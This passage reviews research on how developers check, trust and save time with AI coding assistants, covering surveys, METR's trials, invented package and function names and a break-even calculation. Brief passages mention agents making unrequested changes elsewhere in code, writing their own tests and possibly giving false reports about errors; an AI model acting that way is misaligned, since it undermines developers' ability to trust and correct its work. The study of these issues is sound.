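The right amount of checking also depends on the task. A scientist who changes a plot's colours may only need to look at the plot, but a program that merges two tables can run without an error and still drop half the rows. In 31 of the 88 accounts about debugging, the scientist mentioned no check other than running the code. An error message can disappear whether the new code fixes the fault or only avoids the failing line.

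A strange result can prompt programmers to look more closely at the code. One scientist looked up the function's keyword arguments after noticing that a violin plot, a chart of how data are distributed, was slightly different from what they expected. Others checked the code less the longer they worked on it. One admitted to reading it less and just running it more to see what happened. Experienced programmers didn't report more kinds of checks than beginners, and people who felt more confident in their ability to judge the output didn't report more than those who felt less confident.

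#### Field data on how often people run code

In everyday use, programmers with AI tools seem to test their code less often. Vukovic and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Schrijver and colleagues of more than 26,000 users of JetBrains programming editors. Those with AI tools had longer sessions and typed more per hour, but ran their code fewer times per hour. Vukovic and colleagues treat runs as a rough measure of manual testing and mention excessive trust as a possible risk.

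This doesn't necessarily contradict the laboratory result. Wu and colleagues measured the share of intervals in a short session that involved running code, whereas the JetBrains data count runs per hour of ordinary work. A student with 25 minutes to get a program working has good reason to run it constantly. A professional may spend much longer writing between runs, or may leave testing to an automated system that runs elsewhere. If the professional also produces more code per hour, each run has to test more code. The summary doesn't show whether the AI tools caused the difference, because people who choose them may already work differently.

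### Which faults the studies tested

Some faults cause an error, but others go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. The table shows which faults these studies tested.

| Fault | What the developer sees | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Invented package that nobody has registered | An error at install or import | None planted |
| Invented package that someone has registered | Often no error at install | None planted |
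| Invented function or parameter | Usually an error when the line runs, or an earlier warning from a type checker | Barke and colleagues saw one case but planted none |
| Unused import | No error, though a linter can warn | None planted |
| Wrong logic or values in real code | Often only a wrong result | Tang and colleagues chose code with bugs mainly of this kind |

The studies also provide little evidence about agents. The two from 2022 and the eye-tracking study used Copilot's early completions, and only 1.4% of the scientists named Claude Code as their main tool. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that agents make checking harder. On SWE-bench Verified, agents' patches were consistently longer than the reference solutions, even when the agents solved most of the tasks, so a person has more code to read. An agent may also write the tests for its code, and the developer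 then has to check that those are right too. The argument is convincing, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure how well people check agents' work.

A larger gap is that none of these studies planted invented packages or functions and counted how many developers noticed them. The `handshake()` case shows that a programmer can catch one almost without stopping, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often developers do.

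Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could show developers a mix of real and invented names and record whether they noticed each invention while reading, only after an error, or not at all. The pairs of correct and false completions that Erfanian and colleagues gave to reviewing models would be a good starting point, because each pair differs in a single name or argument. Researchers could also publish harmless packages under some of the invented names in a private registry. The install command would then succeed, as it would after slopsquatting, and developers would have to notice the problem without an error message.

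## Surveys and interviews on trust

Watching programmers shows how they check code, but researchers usually ask them what they believe about the assistant that wrote it. The most widely quoted answers come from Stack Overflow's annual survey.

### What developers answered in 2026

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which came out in October, has 30,903 responses from 169 countries. One question asked people how much they "trust the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their work. The 14,304 people who responded to it chose from six answers:

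| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's trust figures for 2025 and 2026 aren't comparable, because the question changed. For 2026, Stack Overflow adds up the first four answers and reports that more than 87% of respondents have some trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The 2025 question was about the accuracy of the output, and the answers ran from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". A developer who expects frequent mistakes and checks every line could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can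 easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind. The 2025 results also add up to 33%, not 31%.

The new answers also overlap, so someone who uses AI only for low-risk tasks and checks all its output had to choose between two answers. The clearest result is that very few developers trust AI with important decisions.

Most respondents use AI tools anyway. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), an article from a training company, puts the share who use at least one at work at 83%. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so daily. According to the survey's main page, 80% of respondents use AI for at least an hour a day, but the more detailed figures suggest that this percentage covers only daily users.

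Stack Overflow's overview of the 2026 results gives no figures on particular frustrations, so the figures on those below are from 2025.

### Who answers these surveys

Stack Overflow recruits volunteers for the survey, mostly through its own site, blog and emails. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that frequent users of the site are therefore more likely to see the survey, and that the results may not represent developers worldwide. The survey software also blocks access from a few countries, including Iran and Cuba, according to Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026).

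The sample has shrunk from about 65,000 people in 2024 to 49,000 in 2025 and 31,000 in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 64% said they visit Stack Overflow less for simple questions. Developers who rely on AI the most may have stopped visiting and missed the survey, in which case the results on trust would make developers as a whole look more sceptical of AI than they are.

A second large survey, Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026), found more divided opinions than Stack Overflow's. It ran from July to September and had 5,463 respondents. According to its summary, 49% felt positive about AI and 42% negative, although the published counts come to 50% and 39%. In the Stack Overflow survey, 62% were favourable and 22% unfavourable.

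The difference may come from the questions, neither of which measures trust in generated code. Devographics asked for an overall opinion of AI, while Stack Overflow asked about using AI tools at work. A developer can find an assistant useful and still dislike AI because it threatens their job. About a quarter of the Devographics respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that they would have to change careers within five years.

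### Whether trust fell in 2025

The table compares Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) with its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025). Both surveys used the same wording for the trust question, asking "How much do you trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in your development workflow.

| Answer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly trust | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Somewhat trust | 40.3% | 29.6% |
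| Neither trust nor distrust | 26.6% | About 22% (the remainder) |
| Somewhat distrust | 22.5% | 26.1% |
| Highly distrust | 7.9% | 19.6% |

On these figures, trust fell from 43% to 33% and distrust rose from 30% to 46%.

The 29% trust figure also cited for 2025 comes from Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which reports a fall from 40%. Both numbers match the "somewhat trust" row, rounded down, and leave out everyone who highly trusted the output.

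Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) wrongly attributes the change in answers to a neutral option that it says was new in 2025. The 2024 survey already had one.

A more serious problem is that the 2024 figures apparently describe only users of AI tools, while the 2025 figures describe users and non-users together. In 2024, 37,302 people answered the trust question, almost exactly the number who said they used AI tools. In 2025, 33,244 people answered it, nearly as many as the 33,662 who answered the question about use, 21.5% of whom didn't use AI tools.

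This could account for most of the change. If every non-user in 2025 distrusted AI, then 42% of users trusted it and 31% distrusted it, almost the same as in 2024. That is an extreme assumption, and some non-users were surely neutral, so distrust probably did rise among users, but the rise was smaller than the headline figures suggest.

The reported fall in favourable opinions, from 72% to 60%, has the same weakness. The number of answers suggests that the 2024 question went only to people who used AI tools or planned to, while the 2025 question went to everyone. If nobody who rejected AI tools in 2025 viewed them favourably, then 71% of the other respondents did, so opinion may have barely changed. Stack Overflow publishes anonymised individual responses, so anyone could check this by comparing only the users in both years.

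### Trust and reliance

The share of respondents who use AI tools rose from 62% to 79% over the same year. A real fall in trust would be consistent with this rise, because trust and reliance are different. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) criticises studies that equate trust with accepting an assistant's suggestions. Trust is an attitude, while accepting a suggestion is an action that also depends on deadlines, the task and the consequences of a mistake.

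Suppose a developer needs five minutes to write a function but only one minute to check a suggested version. If 60% of suggestions are right, using the assistant takes three minutes on average, because the developer always spends one minute checking and 40% of the time spends another five writing the function by hand. The assistant saves time as long as more than 20% of its suggestions are right. A developer could therefore distrust the assistant and still use it all day, provided the checks catch the errors.

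Use can also rise while trust falls if assistants become faster or easier to check without becoming more accurate, or if employers expect people to use them. Average trust also falls if new users are more sceptical than existing ones, even when nobody changes their mind.

Vukovic and colleagues surveyed employees of one technology company in 2025. Of the 57 who responded, 44 reported a productivity gain of at least 25%, yet many kept only 25–50% of the code that the assistant generated.

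Baltes and colleagues also describe a disagreement about whether trust is compatible with checking. A standard definition in psychology treats trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", whether or not the first party can monitor the second. Some philosophers hold that monitoring someone rules out trusting them. On that view, the 48% of respondents who say they trust AI output when they can easily verify it are describing reliance with checks rather than trust.

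Trust is well calibrated if it matches how reliable the assistant is. People who trust it too much use it where they shouldn't, and people who trust it too little avoid it where it would help. Vukovic and colleagues summarise an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 people did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts wrote more secure code.

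### What developers base their trust on

Participants in *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (2023) judged an assistant's ability mainly by its practical benefits, such as time saved. They also cared whether it served their longer-term goals, such as learning, and whether they understood and accepted how the model worked. Their trust varied with the task. One participant trusted AI with small jobs that were "standard and common" but didn't expect it to be useful for "open-ended stuff". Others wanted it only to make suggestions, not to write production code.

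If developers judge an assistant by the time it saves, the time lost to an invented name should affect their trust more than the invention itself. A wrong method name that causes an afternoon of debugging may do much more harm to trust than one the editor underlines at once, though the study didn't test this.

A more recent study suggests that developers aren't always so selective in practice. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers between November 2025 and January 2026, then watched them use Google's Gemini CLI for security-related coding tasks. The engineers showed similar trust in routine boilerplate and in security-critical code. None mentioned security requirements in their first prompt, not even those who had just explained the relevant risks in the interview.

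Whether the engineers had entered the profession before or after AI assistants became common didn't reliably predict how well they handled security. Some had devised their own precautions, such as restricting what an agent may do or asking the assistant at the end whether any security problems remained. Bappy and colleagues found these precautions effective when the engineers used them. Asking the assistant is probably the weaker of the two, because the model may miss the same problem twice.

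Fifteen people are too few to estimate how common any of this is. But the difference between what the engineers knew and what they typed is a good reason not to assume that survey answers about trust describe behaviour.

### The same engineers six months apart

Stack Overflow surveys a different group each year, so its results can't show whether individual developers change their minds. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers who used AI assistants, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first round had 158 eligible participants and the second had 101, with 95 people in both.

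In each round, 84% of respondents said that AI had improved their productivity. Of the engineers in both rounds, 77% gave the same productivity rating the second time. The share who said that AI had worsened at least one of three aspects of their experience as a developer rose from 14% to 27%. The aspects were mental effort, the speed and usefulness of feedback, and the ability to work without interruption.

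Vella and Blincoe call this a paradox of steady productivity and "eroding developer experience", but the evidence of erosion is mixed. The average rating for feedback rose significantly. The other two averages fell, but the drops were not statistically significant, and all three stayed on the positive side of the scale. The productivity figures are also opinions, and controlled experiments are a better test of whether developers work faster.

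Code quality remained the engineers' most common top concern, although the share who ranked it first fell from 44% to 36%. Maintainability, or how easy the code will be to change later, was the top concern for 19%, up from 3%. That was the only significant change in the rankings, and it may reflect problems that take months to appear.

The study did not measure trust numerically, but many engineers wrote about it, some describing more trust and others less. One said they had been much more cautious six months earlier and had checked more facts. Another now spent more time asking whether the code was correct, maintainable, secure or "just probabilistic hallucination". A third had lost confidence in colleagues who used AI heavily, and doubted that they knew what their own code did.

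One comment comes close to describing an invented function. An engineer said the assistant kept using methods that were no longer relevant, even after they specified the library version, so they went to the documentation instead. This fits Cipollone and colleagues' finding that naming the version makes no measurable difference to accuracy. The engineer relied less on the assistant for that task but didn't say whether their trust in it fell more generally.

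These results come from a narrow group. The researchers recruited mainly through their professional networks, and 41% of the first-round participants lived in New Zealand. Both rounds also excluded anyone who wasn't using an assistant, including any engineers who had stopped because they didn't trust it. The study ended in April 2025, before coding agents became common.

### Whether invented names lower trust

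None of these surveys or interviews establishes that developers trust an assistant less when it keeps inventing functions, though it seems obvious that they would.

In its 2025 survey, Stack Overflow asked which problems people had encountered when using AI tools. Of 31,476 respondents, 66% chose "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", and 45% chose debugging that takes more time. (The company's blog post about the results swaps these two percentages.) The list had no separate answer for invented names or unneeded code. The closest answer, "almost right", is much broader. It covers code that calls the nonexistent method `remove_nulls` on a pandas table, but also code with a wrong boundary or a missing requirement. Respondents didn't say whether the problems they chose had affected their trust.

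Other surveys have the same limitation:

- **Challenges for teams.** In 2024, 66% of respondents told Stack Overflow that distrust of the output was a challenge for their company or team, and 63% said that the tools lacked knowledge of the team's code. Missing knowledge can make an assistant guess internal function names, but it can also lead to many other faults.
- **Reasons for not using assistants.** Vukovic and colleagues summarise a survey of 410 developers by Liang and colleagues. The main reasons were code that didn't meet the requirements (54%) and difficulty controlling the output (48%).

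#### Complaints about Visual Studio Code

Public complaints could show what bothers developers without limiting them to options a researcher chose. In *How Developers Discuss Generative AI*, Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues (2026) collected issues from January 2021 to June 2026 from the public tracker of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's widely used code editor. Users file issues to report faults or request features. A classifier identified 25,227 of the collected issues as related to AI.

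In a hand-labelled sample of 169 of these issues, only four (2.4%) were mainly about hallucination. Almost half were about bugs, and 21% were about productivity and workflow. Typical complaints involved agents that failed to run, sign-in problems, usage limits and billing. Because the sample is small, the true share for hallucination could be from about 1% to 6%. The category also doesn't separate invented names from other false output.

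The low share is weak evidence of how much invented names bother people, because the tracker is for reporting faults in the editor. A developer who gets a made-up function will usually correct it or ask the assistant to try again rather than report it, since Microsoft's editor team can't fix the model's answer. In the session logs that Tang and colleagues studied, developers did complain about faulty code directly to the agent.

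#### Experiments on errors and trust

Two literature reviews suggest how different errors might affect trust. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025) reports that users may forgive occasional errors but tend to lose trust in models whose output is unpredictable or surprising. *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (2025) lists inconsistent and overly complex suggestions among the factors that reduce trust. Unneeded code could make a suggestion overly complex, and an invented name may be surprising, at least the first time. But these findings are general, and neither review compares invented names with other faults.

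An experiment could settle the question by varying the assistant's errors and measuring trust afterwards. The closest studies vary or measure something else:

- *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) tested how explanations affect trust in an AI reviewer of Python code. It measured trust at only one point, and participants faced no real consequences if they accepted a wrong recommendation.
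- *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) measured how students' trust changed during their first use of Copilot and asked why. This links trust to the whole experience, not to one kind of fault.
- Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Pareek and colleagues on restoring trust after an AI system fails. Updating the model worked best, and denying the failure tended to deepen distrust. So an agent's false report about an error might damage trust more than the error itself.

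An invented name could damage trust either more or less than an ordinary bug. It is clear evidence that the assistant didn't check what it wrote, and it can look foolish once the developer notices. But it also tends to cause an obvious error, and the programmer who received the invented `handshake()` replaced it and carried on. A logic error that reaches customers could damage trust far more, even though the developer might blame themselves for missing it.

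To separate these effects, researchers could randomly assign developers to assistants that make the same number of mistakes, but each of a different kind, such as invented functions, wrong logic or unused imports. They would measure trust before developers use the assistant, just after, and again some weeks later. They would also need to record how long each mistake took to fix, since developers may be reacting to the lost time rather than to the fact that a function was invented.

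## Controlled experiments on time saved and lost

To test whether an assistant saves time, researchers randomly choose which developers may use AI, or on which tasks, and compare how long the work takes or how much gets done. In these randomized trials, work with AI has taken anywhere from less than half the time taken without it to about a fifth more. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the trials differ so much in their tasks, participants and measures.

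### Slower with AI in early 2025

The best-known trial to find a slowdown was run by METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects contained more than 1.1 million lines of code.

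Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bug fixes, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The 246 tasks took an average of two hours. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks on which AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for this.

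#### Rejected suggestions and cleaning up

The developers accepted less than 44% of what Cursor generated. All of them said they needed to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three-quarters said they read every line of that code.

In the 44 AI-assisted tasks with usable screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and another 4% waiting for it. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that would be about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 minutes of waiting. Developers also had to write prompts, but they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information than without AI.

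Some of the wasted time involved unneeded code. One developer said the AI had made "weird changes in other parts of the code", which took time to find and remove. Another often simplified the code after accepting it. A third spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then reverted everything and wrote the solution by hand.

Becker and colleagues don't report how much of this time went on invented names. The 9% includes time spent on every kind of fault and on code that turned out to be fine. It may also leave out some time lost to invented names, since working out why a call to a non-existent function fails would probably count as testing and debugging.

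#### Possible reasons for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues found some evidence for five of 20 possible explanations: too much optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with the project, the size of the projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the developers had but the AI lacked. They call this analysis speculative because the trial was too small to test each explanation properly.

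AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. But one developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points in version control) thought AI had saved three hours.

Inexperience with Cursor is a less convincing explanation. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they were slowed down about as much as the others. All of them might still have improved with much more practice.

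### Perceived and measured speed

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted a 39% cut, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

The trial relied on times that the developers reported for each task, so their own records contradicted their overall impression. They misjudged the effect of AI but forecast how long each task would take reasonably well. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

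One possible reason is that tasks can feel faster when they take less effort, and some developers did find the work easier with AI. The developers also never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way.

Later self-reported speedups are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Respondents estimated a smaller gain in the value of their work, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI makes some less important tasks quick enough to be worth doing. For example, a researcher might spend minutes building an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, but the project may barely need it.

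METR gives reasons to doubt the respondents' answers. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

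However, the tools had improved a great deal since early 2025, so the respondents may be more accurate than the developers in the trial were. Subtracting the 2025 gap of about 40 percentage points between perceived and measured time would not reliably correct a newer survey.

### METR's second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025 and reported on it the following February, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). It involved 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

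| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In METR's formula, a negative number means less time, so −50% would mean that tasks took half as long. "A speedup of -18%" therefore means that tasks took 18% less time, though the phrase could sound like a slowdown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) confirms this, saying that the newer models appear to speed developers up.

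Both intervals for the second trial include zero, so neither result alone rules out a small slowdown. The apparently large change among returning developers comes from only ten of the original 16, who may not be typical of the whole group.

#### The missing developers and tasks

More seriously, the trial probably missed much of the work on which AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction.

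Suppose 100 tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 5% for 60 of them and by 50% for the other 40. The average saving is 23%. But if developers keep the 40 tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 5%.

Other problems arose after the random draw. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they mostly abandoned the slowest tasks, working without AI would look faster than it was. Developers who used agents also had trouble reporting their time, because they often worked on something else while the agent ran.

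#### How large the speedup might be

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this view on conversations with participants, the raw results and the direction of the selection problem. It considers its estimates a probable lower bound on the speedup, but only very weak evidence of how large the speedup is.

This reasoning is plausible, but it depends partly on developers' expectations being accurate. They held back tasks on which they expected AI to help, and in the first trial such expectations were badly wrong. If those expectations were wrong again, the missing tasks would matter less.

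An independent analysis suggests that developers' expectations had some predictive value this time. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across all the available data, with 12% for tasks on which developers had expected to save at least an hour and 5% for the rest. TFD gives no confidence intervals, so the difference could be due to chance. TFD also chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference.

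TFD then assumed that half of the data was missing and that the missing half resembled the most favourable cases in the trial, which gave a speedup of about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour AI, but the true speedup could be higher, because the missing tasks could have gone better than any that developers submitted.

### Trials that found gains

Most earlier trials found that AI saved time. In the most quoted one, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a basic web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster, which Becker and colleagues, in their comparison of the trials, take to mean 55.8% less time.

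The task suited the assistant well. It was small and self-contained, developers could see the automatic tests their code had to pass, and the models' training data probably included many similar programs. Invented names should also be less of a problem under these conditions, because the functions are common and the tests would expose most inventions quickly.

Google's internal trial, by Paradis and colleagues (2024), found a smaller saving of 21%. It also used an artificial task, and the researchers didn't say which models the developers used.

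Cui and colleagues studied ordinary work in three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. According to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), among 4,867 developers, those with an assistant completed 26.08% more tasks, and the less experienced gained most. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

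The 26% is a combined figure, so the gain at each company may differ. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) gives separate figures from another paper by Cui and colleagues: 12.9–21.8% more pull requests a week at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% more at Accenture.

#### Faster but still insecure

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, hired 44 freelance Java developers for tasks involving security functions, which are easy to use wrongly. Each developer did one task with Copilot and one without any AI, and the researchers randomly assigned them to different orders and combinations.

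The easier task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. All the developers succeeded, averaging 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. The harder task was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it. The average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without.

These are large gains, although 62 minutes may be a poor measure of the harder task because more than half of the developers working without AI didn't complete it. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a current assistant might do better.

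None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For example, every program for the encrypted connection failed to check that the certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker could impersonate the server. Such code runs without failing and calls real functions, so these flaws are coding errors rather than hallucinations.

Most developers nevertheless believed their code was secure. They assessed their code once for each task and acknowledged a security problem in only 11 of the 88 assessments. Copilot had no statistically significant effect on this, so AI alone doesn't explain the overconfidence.

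When Mousavi and colleagues later added a request for a security review to the saved conversations, Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption protocol and 42% of the missing name checks. The request helped much less with the Gmail programs. A developer who stopped timing when the code first worked would have missed the remaining faults and the time needed to fix them.

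### Why the results differ

The main trials measured quite different things:

| Trial | Work | Developers | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One small new program | Mixed experience | 55.8% less time |
| Google | One artificial task | Google employees | 21% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary company work | Mixed experience | 26% more completed tasks |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Two short security tasks | Freelancers, some new to the functions | 46% and 63% less time |
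| METR, early 2025 | Real tasks in large projects | Experts on their own code | 19% more time |

The slowdown METR found is more likely due to the type of work than to the models, because its developers used newer models than those in the trials by Peng and by Cui. A change to a million-line project can break existing code, which a new program doesn't have, and must follow rules that the maintainers may never have written down.

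A developer's familiarity with the code affects how long a task takes without an assistant. A developer who has never used Google's sign-in functions has to read the documentation first, and an assistant can save much of that time. Someone who has maintained a project for five years may know exactly which three lines to change, so the assistant can save little time, and the developer still has to check its output.

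General programming experience is harder to separate from familiarity. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers, who probably also knew their company's code less well. METR's developers were experienced programmers who also knew their code well. Its comparison of familiar and unfamiliar tasks is useful because it involves the same people, but it is too small to be conclusive.

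#### Time, tasks and finished software

Some of these percentages measure time per task, and others measure the number of tasks completed. If a task takes 21% less time, a developer can do about 27% more tasks in the same number of hours. Google's 21% reduction is therefore very close to the 26% increase that Cui and colleagues found. A 55.8% cut in time would mean more than twice as many tasks.

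Completed tasks are also a less reliable measure than time. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, and a developer can produce more by splitting work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before the random draw, though developers could still expand the task later. In the first trial, developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

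*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reports that randomized field experiments are split between those that found no significant change in pull requests and those that found a significant increase. Its own study of Microsoft in early 2026 found that engineers who adopted Claude Code or Copilot's command-line agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Microsoft didn't assign the agents at random, so some of the increase could be due to differences between adopters and others that the analysis missed. The engineers also already had other versions of Copilot, so the increase reflects adding an agent to those tools.

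Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Both assistants and agents increased coding productivity, but the gains didn't fully carry through to software output. With agents, reviews took longer, included more comments and led to more revisions. A trial that stops when the author finishes the code would count the time the author saved but miss the reviewer's extra work.

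Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure coding assistants' effect on productivity. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research, while a typical study used five. They conclude that assistants can help but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for all settings.

### Experiments from the second half of 2026

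The newest experiments also give very different results. In *Design-System-Aware Development with AI* (2026), developers built two app interfaces from detailed designs. With AI, the average time fell from 388 to 163 minutes for Android and from 536 to 164 minutes for Angular, a framework for web apps. Like the web server, both interfaces were new work with a clear target.

In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) found almost no benefit from using an AI agent at a small company that programs industrial robots. On each of two days, four engineers worked on six kinds of task, spending half the day with an agent and half without AI. The agent didn't make them faster or improve how well their programs worked, except on a task that required a lot of repetitive code.

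This was a hard test for several reasons. The programs were in RAPID, a language used only for one manufacturer's robots, and models have probably seen little of it in training. Jain and colleagues' results for rare cloud functions suggest that this lack of exposure would lead to more invalid calls. Customer data was confidential, so the agent had to use GPT-OSS 120B, an open model that ran on the company's own server, instead of a leading commercial one. The engineers also checked robot movements in a visual simulator, which the agent couldn't see.

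Results with the agent improved on the second day, eight weeks later. By then the engineers had more practice, and the researchers had given the agent the RAPID manual, so it isn't clear which change helped. Four engineers are too few to generalise from, but the improvement is a reason to be cautious about results from trials that last only an hour or two.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot that compared two generations of AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

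This suggests that results from older models can become outdated quickly, at least for this kind of task. But everyone in the pilot used AI, so the pilot doesn't show how much time either model saves compared with working without AI. No published trial seems to have compared the frontier models of late 2026 with no AI on developers' own work yet. Such a trial would be hard to run if the best users refuse to work without AI.

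### A break-even calculation

No trial isolates the cost of invented names. The trials compare AI with no AI, so their results combine every benefit and every fault. A simple calculation can still show which quantities matter most:

```
net minutes per suggestion = (1 − p)s − c − p[df + (1 − d)L]
```

The values below are illustrative, not measured:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a suggestion contains an invented name | 0.03 |
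| s | Minutes saved by a suggestion without one | 4 |
| c | Minutes spent checking each suggestion | 1 |
| d | Share of invented names caught promptly | 0.95 |
| f | Minutes to repair one that is caught | 5 |
| L | Minutes lost to one that is missed | 120 |

Averaged over all suggestions, the good ones save 0.97 × 4 = 3.88 minutes. Checking each suggestion takes 1 minute. An invented name loses the developer an average of 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 120 = 10.75 minutes, but only 3% of suggestions contain one, so the average loss is 0.32 minutes per suggestion. The developer's net gain is about 2.6 minutes per suggestion.

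If the other values stay the same, the gain disappears when p reaches about 0.20, or one suggestion in five. The 0.03 used here is close to Churilov's benchmark rates for invented packages, but those rates exclude invented functions and parameters.

At p = 0.03, developers lose an average of 0.44 minutes per suggestion to invented names, including 0.12 minutes of savings lost because the suggestion was no use. Routine checking takes more than twice as long, at one minute per suggestion. That minute should not all be attributed to invented names, since developers would still need to check for ordinary bugs if models never invented anything.

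#### When a missed fault is expensive

The result depends heavily on L. Two hours might be reasonable for a wrong method name that causes a confusing failure the next day. A fault that reaches customers could cost far more:

| Loss from a missed fault | Cost of invented names per suggestion | Net gain per suggestion | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.4 minutes | 2.6 minutes | 20% |
| 20 hours | 2.1 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 4.4% |
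| 80 hours | 7.5 minutes | −4.5 minutes | 1.2% |

The faults start to take more time than the checking when L is about 8 hours. When L is about 30 hours, the assistant no longer saves any time, even though only one suggestion in 667 contains an invented name that the developer misses.

L is an average, so a rare disaster can raise it considerably. If one missed name in 1,000 led a developer to install a malicious package, and the cleanup took 1,000 hours, the average loss would rise from 2 hours to about 3. Nobody has measured how often this happens. The calculation counts only working time, not stolen data or money.

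A developer might skip the routine check and wait for an error when the code runs. With a loss of 2 hours, this would save time overall if errors promptly revealed more than about 66% of the invented names. With a loss of 20 hours, they would have to reveal more than 92%. Skipping the check therefore makes more sense for a throwaway script than for a payment system, even before counting the other bugs a check might catch.

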